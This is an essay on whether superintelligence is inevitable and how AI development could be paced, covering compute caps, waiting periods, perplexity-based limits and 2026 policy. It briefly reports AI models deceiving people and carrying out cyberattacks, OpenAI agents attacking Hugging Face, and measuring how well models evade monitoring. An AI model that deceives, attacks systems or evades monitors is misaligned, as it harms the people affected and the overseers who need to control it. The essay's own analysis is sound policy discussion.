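Buyers might stay with an early design even if another would have been better, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first reactor of design A costs 100, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. Design B also starts at 100, but its cost falls by 25% with each doubling. A navy has already paid for eight reactors of design A.

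| Reactors built of that design | Cost of the latest one, design A | Cost of the latest one, design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 64 | 56 |
| 8 | 51 | 42 |

The next customer can buy another A reactor for 49 or the first B for 100, and will choose A. So will every later customer, because A keeps getting cheaper while B stays at 100. B would be the cheaper choice from its sixth reactor on, but someone has to pay extra for the first five. A government could pay the extra, and it would cost least before A had a long lead.

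AI companies may be in a similar position, since they have built their chips, software and staff around large neural networks. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. *Human agency at stake* summarises another reply, that the outcomes of technology diverge and history depends partly on chance.

Barnett and colleagues think competition will remove one such choice, between tools that help workers and AI that replaces them. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a company could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is a strong argument that businesses will prefer full automation once it works well and costs less. It doesn't cover how the robots should reason, who should own them or whether people can inspect their decisions, and early choices about these things could last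 a long time.

### Cloning and nuclear power

Human cloning and nuclear power are two of the best-known technologies that people have held back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that a cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

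Borretti is right that societies often give up large economic benefits because they fear harm, but he exaggerates when he writes that nuclear power is effectively illegal everywhere. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, while France gets about two thirds of its electricity from them.

| | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Leading AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | probably within reach of a well-equipped laboratory | billions of dollars per power station | hundreds of billions of dollars for the leading companies |
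| Secrecy | fairly easy to hide | almost impossible to hide | large data centres are hard to hide, but new algorithms and stolen models are easier |
| Rewards | decades away | immediate, but other fuels can replace it | immediate, with few substitutes |

AI is expensive and visible, like nuclear power, so it should be easier to control than cloning. But its rewards are more like those of nuclear weapons, which makes it much harder to give up. Nuclear power shows that governments can change how quickly an expensive and useful technology spreads, even when the science is well understood. Neither nuclear power nor cloning shows that people could prevent superintelligence forever.

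Grace lists other technologies that people delayed despite their value. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about half a million people a year. One cautious regulator discouraged work that companies elsewhere could in principle have done, so the delay didn't require global coordination. But a vaccine doesn't help a country defeat its rivals, so the example is weaker evidence about a technology with military uses.

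Borretti's best evidence that AI development could be stopped is how few organisations can advance it. He counts two leading companies, both in the same city, and a small group of researchers who move between them. Only the United States and China are seriously competing. This concentration makes AI much easier to stop than a technology that anyone could build in a basement.

This concentration may not last. The computing power needed to match an existing model falls every year, by a factor of about three on the lowest estimates. If it fell sixfold a year, an ability that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $46 million in three years. Governments might then have hundreds of organisations to watch instead of a few. Restrictions on the largest companies would therefore gain time, but would become less effective unless better algorithms stayed secret or research on them slowed.

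In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect delay. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products widely. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also reject technological determinism.

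The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for hospitals and courts. It applies much less to AI companies, which have already changed how they do research within a few months. A laboratory could build a superintelligence long before most businesses had learned to use the previous models. In that case, slow adoption would give society more time to adapt its workplaces but no extra time to make the superintelligence safe.

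### Chips and money

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to measure, so many proposals start there. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, while the company uses 51% to serve its customers, so it could keep earning money while its research slowed. Companies would log what each group of chips was doing, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

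Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of the delay. The formula gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, so cutting computing power to 30% of its former level would slow research to about 58% of its former pace. If superintelligence needs as much research as laboratories would do in six years at today's pace, and researchers don't get any faster, the work would take about ten years at the reduced pace, a delay of about four years.

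| Computing power for research | Time to superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.0 years |
| falls to 30% at once, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.0 years |
| grows 1.5-fold a year | 4.1 years |
| stays level | 6.0 years |

A large one-time cut delays the date by only a year, because growth makes up for the lost chips in about 16 months. Keeping computing power level delays it by three years. The example leaves out AI's help with its own development. AI researchers run on the same chips, so a cut could slow research more than the table shows. But if AI quickly improved its own software, even level computing power might not hold AI back for long.

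Money affects how AI develops because the chips are so expensive. The political scientist Dave Karpf argues that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable, and that laws change what is profitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He also doubts that company leaders should set the pace, since Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely worry about safety and also benefit from rules that hold back its rivals, so outsiders have good reason to want a say in those rules.

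### Making the loop wait

Law can also limit how soon AI helps build its successor. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

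In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the *AI 2027* team's model to estimate the effect. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
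| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The delays grow later, when AI does more of the work and each lost week would have brought more progress.

A waiting period changes what kind of growth is possible. If every improvement has to wait at least 60 days, no more than about six can build on each other in a year. Ord showed that such a minimum rules out a vertical asymptote but not a dangerous explosion. Companies might also split a big improvement into many small ones and argue that none was significant enough to trigger the wait.

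Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. This delay is at least six weeks, longer than a 14-day wait, but in Lifland's model it delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime. Delaying one visible event can therefore have very little effect on the final date, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect in this case.

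Amodei believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use them well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is far more to study.

Lifland thinks safety will take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while the government seeks an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. His position is hard to dismiss if safety does take many years, because every waiting period in his table is shorter than a year.

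### What should a limit measure?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for restraint in September, writing that no laboratory had solved safety well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. But he also saw a strong reason to continue, since people may need more intelligent AI to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. It is at least a difficult trade-off, because each new defensive system could become a source of risk.

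In November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the common limits be based on perplexity, among other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would have to reach a stated safety milestone, such as a new way to monitor what models are doing, before passing a limit. He expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

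Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate it. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their errors per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. Measuring the error per letter would remove this difference.

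Kaplan supports shared limits but objects to basing them only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because it reflects only the first stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, describes his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index of ability, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

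Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by making a model look worse at predicting text without making it less capable. Even honest companies might shift their effort to the later stage of training, where models learn by trial and error, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close some loopholes, but companies would have to agree on more numbers, including research speed-ups that even their own staff find hard to estimate.

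### What is in force in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but neither response bound their companies to a limit.

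At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves.

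| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Common limits based on perplexity or other measures | proposed; companies have not agreed on a limit |
| 60 to 90 day wait before a new model helps with AI research | proposed by Amodei for a future US law |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | adopted voluntarily, as an experiment |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | in effect until at least January |
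| White House accord | signed, but voluntary |
| Incident hotline between the United States and China | the White House has taken steps to set it up |
| Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | proposed controls on chips; Amodei supports all three |
| US export controls on advanced chips | legally binding |

California law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and European Union law requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law sets a maximum pace for AI development. Export controls can slow China's progress, but they don't limit how quickly American companies improve their models. So the main deliberate limits on the pace of development are the ones companies choose for themselves.

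Some AI companies have chosen to hold back. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. However, a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it for research. Anthropic also describes its steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so it could reverse them if a rival pulled ahead.

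### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast about AI can change what investors and governments do, whereas a forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the eclipse. In the example with six years of research, superintelligence takes three years if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and about four if it grows 1.5-fold. If a forecaster predicts three years and investors respond by paying for the faster growth, the forecast comes true. If the forecaster had predicted four years and investors had been more cautious, that forecast could also have come true. A correct forecast therefore would not show that the date had been fixed in advance.

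The same forecast can also make itself wrong. If a prediction that superintelligence was three years away frightened governments into holding computing power constant, it would take six years instead. Something similar may have happened with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the number of countries with nuclear weapons has never come close to that range. Kennedy's warning was one of many reasons for this, but its failure to come true doesn't mean it was unreasonable.

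AI forecasts can speed up AI development or slow it down. Companies use the promise of powerful AI to raise money, while Amodei gave the recent acceleration as one of his two reasons for slowing down. A separate forecast for each policy is therefore more useful than a single date. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 if computing power keeps growing and a 20% chance if it stays level. If governments then froze computing power, only the second forecast should count towards the forecaster's record.

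Belief in inevitability can have a similar effect even without a date. In the game between two countries, each holds back only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If both governments are convinced that somebody will build superintelligence, each will build it, and the result will seem to confirm their belief. Borretti sees this reasoning in company executives, who conclude that they must build it first, and in security officials, who conclude that they must beat China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic, that its effort to lead on safety also encourages its rivals to race.

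Believing that a technology is inevitable also affects politics. Voters who think it will arrive anyway have little reason to debate whether they want it, and can debate only how to adapt. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to see technologies as unavoidable, and describes the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism.

Borretti also thinks the belief keeps AI safety researchers from considering whether to stop. This is true of some, but Lifland wants a pause, and his team has published detailed plans for an international slowdown. People who think superintelligence will probably come can still try to delay it and prepare for it, and even a delay of a few years may be worthwhile.

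Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, hope to hasten full automation because they believe it would bring enormous wealth and longer lives. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to join the company and "help accelerate the inevitable". If new engineers can make full automation come sooner, its date is not yet fixed.
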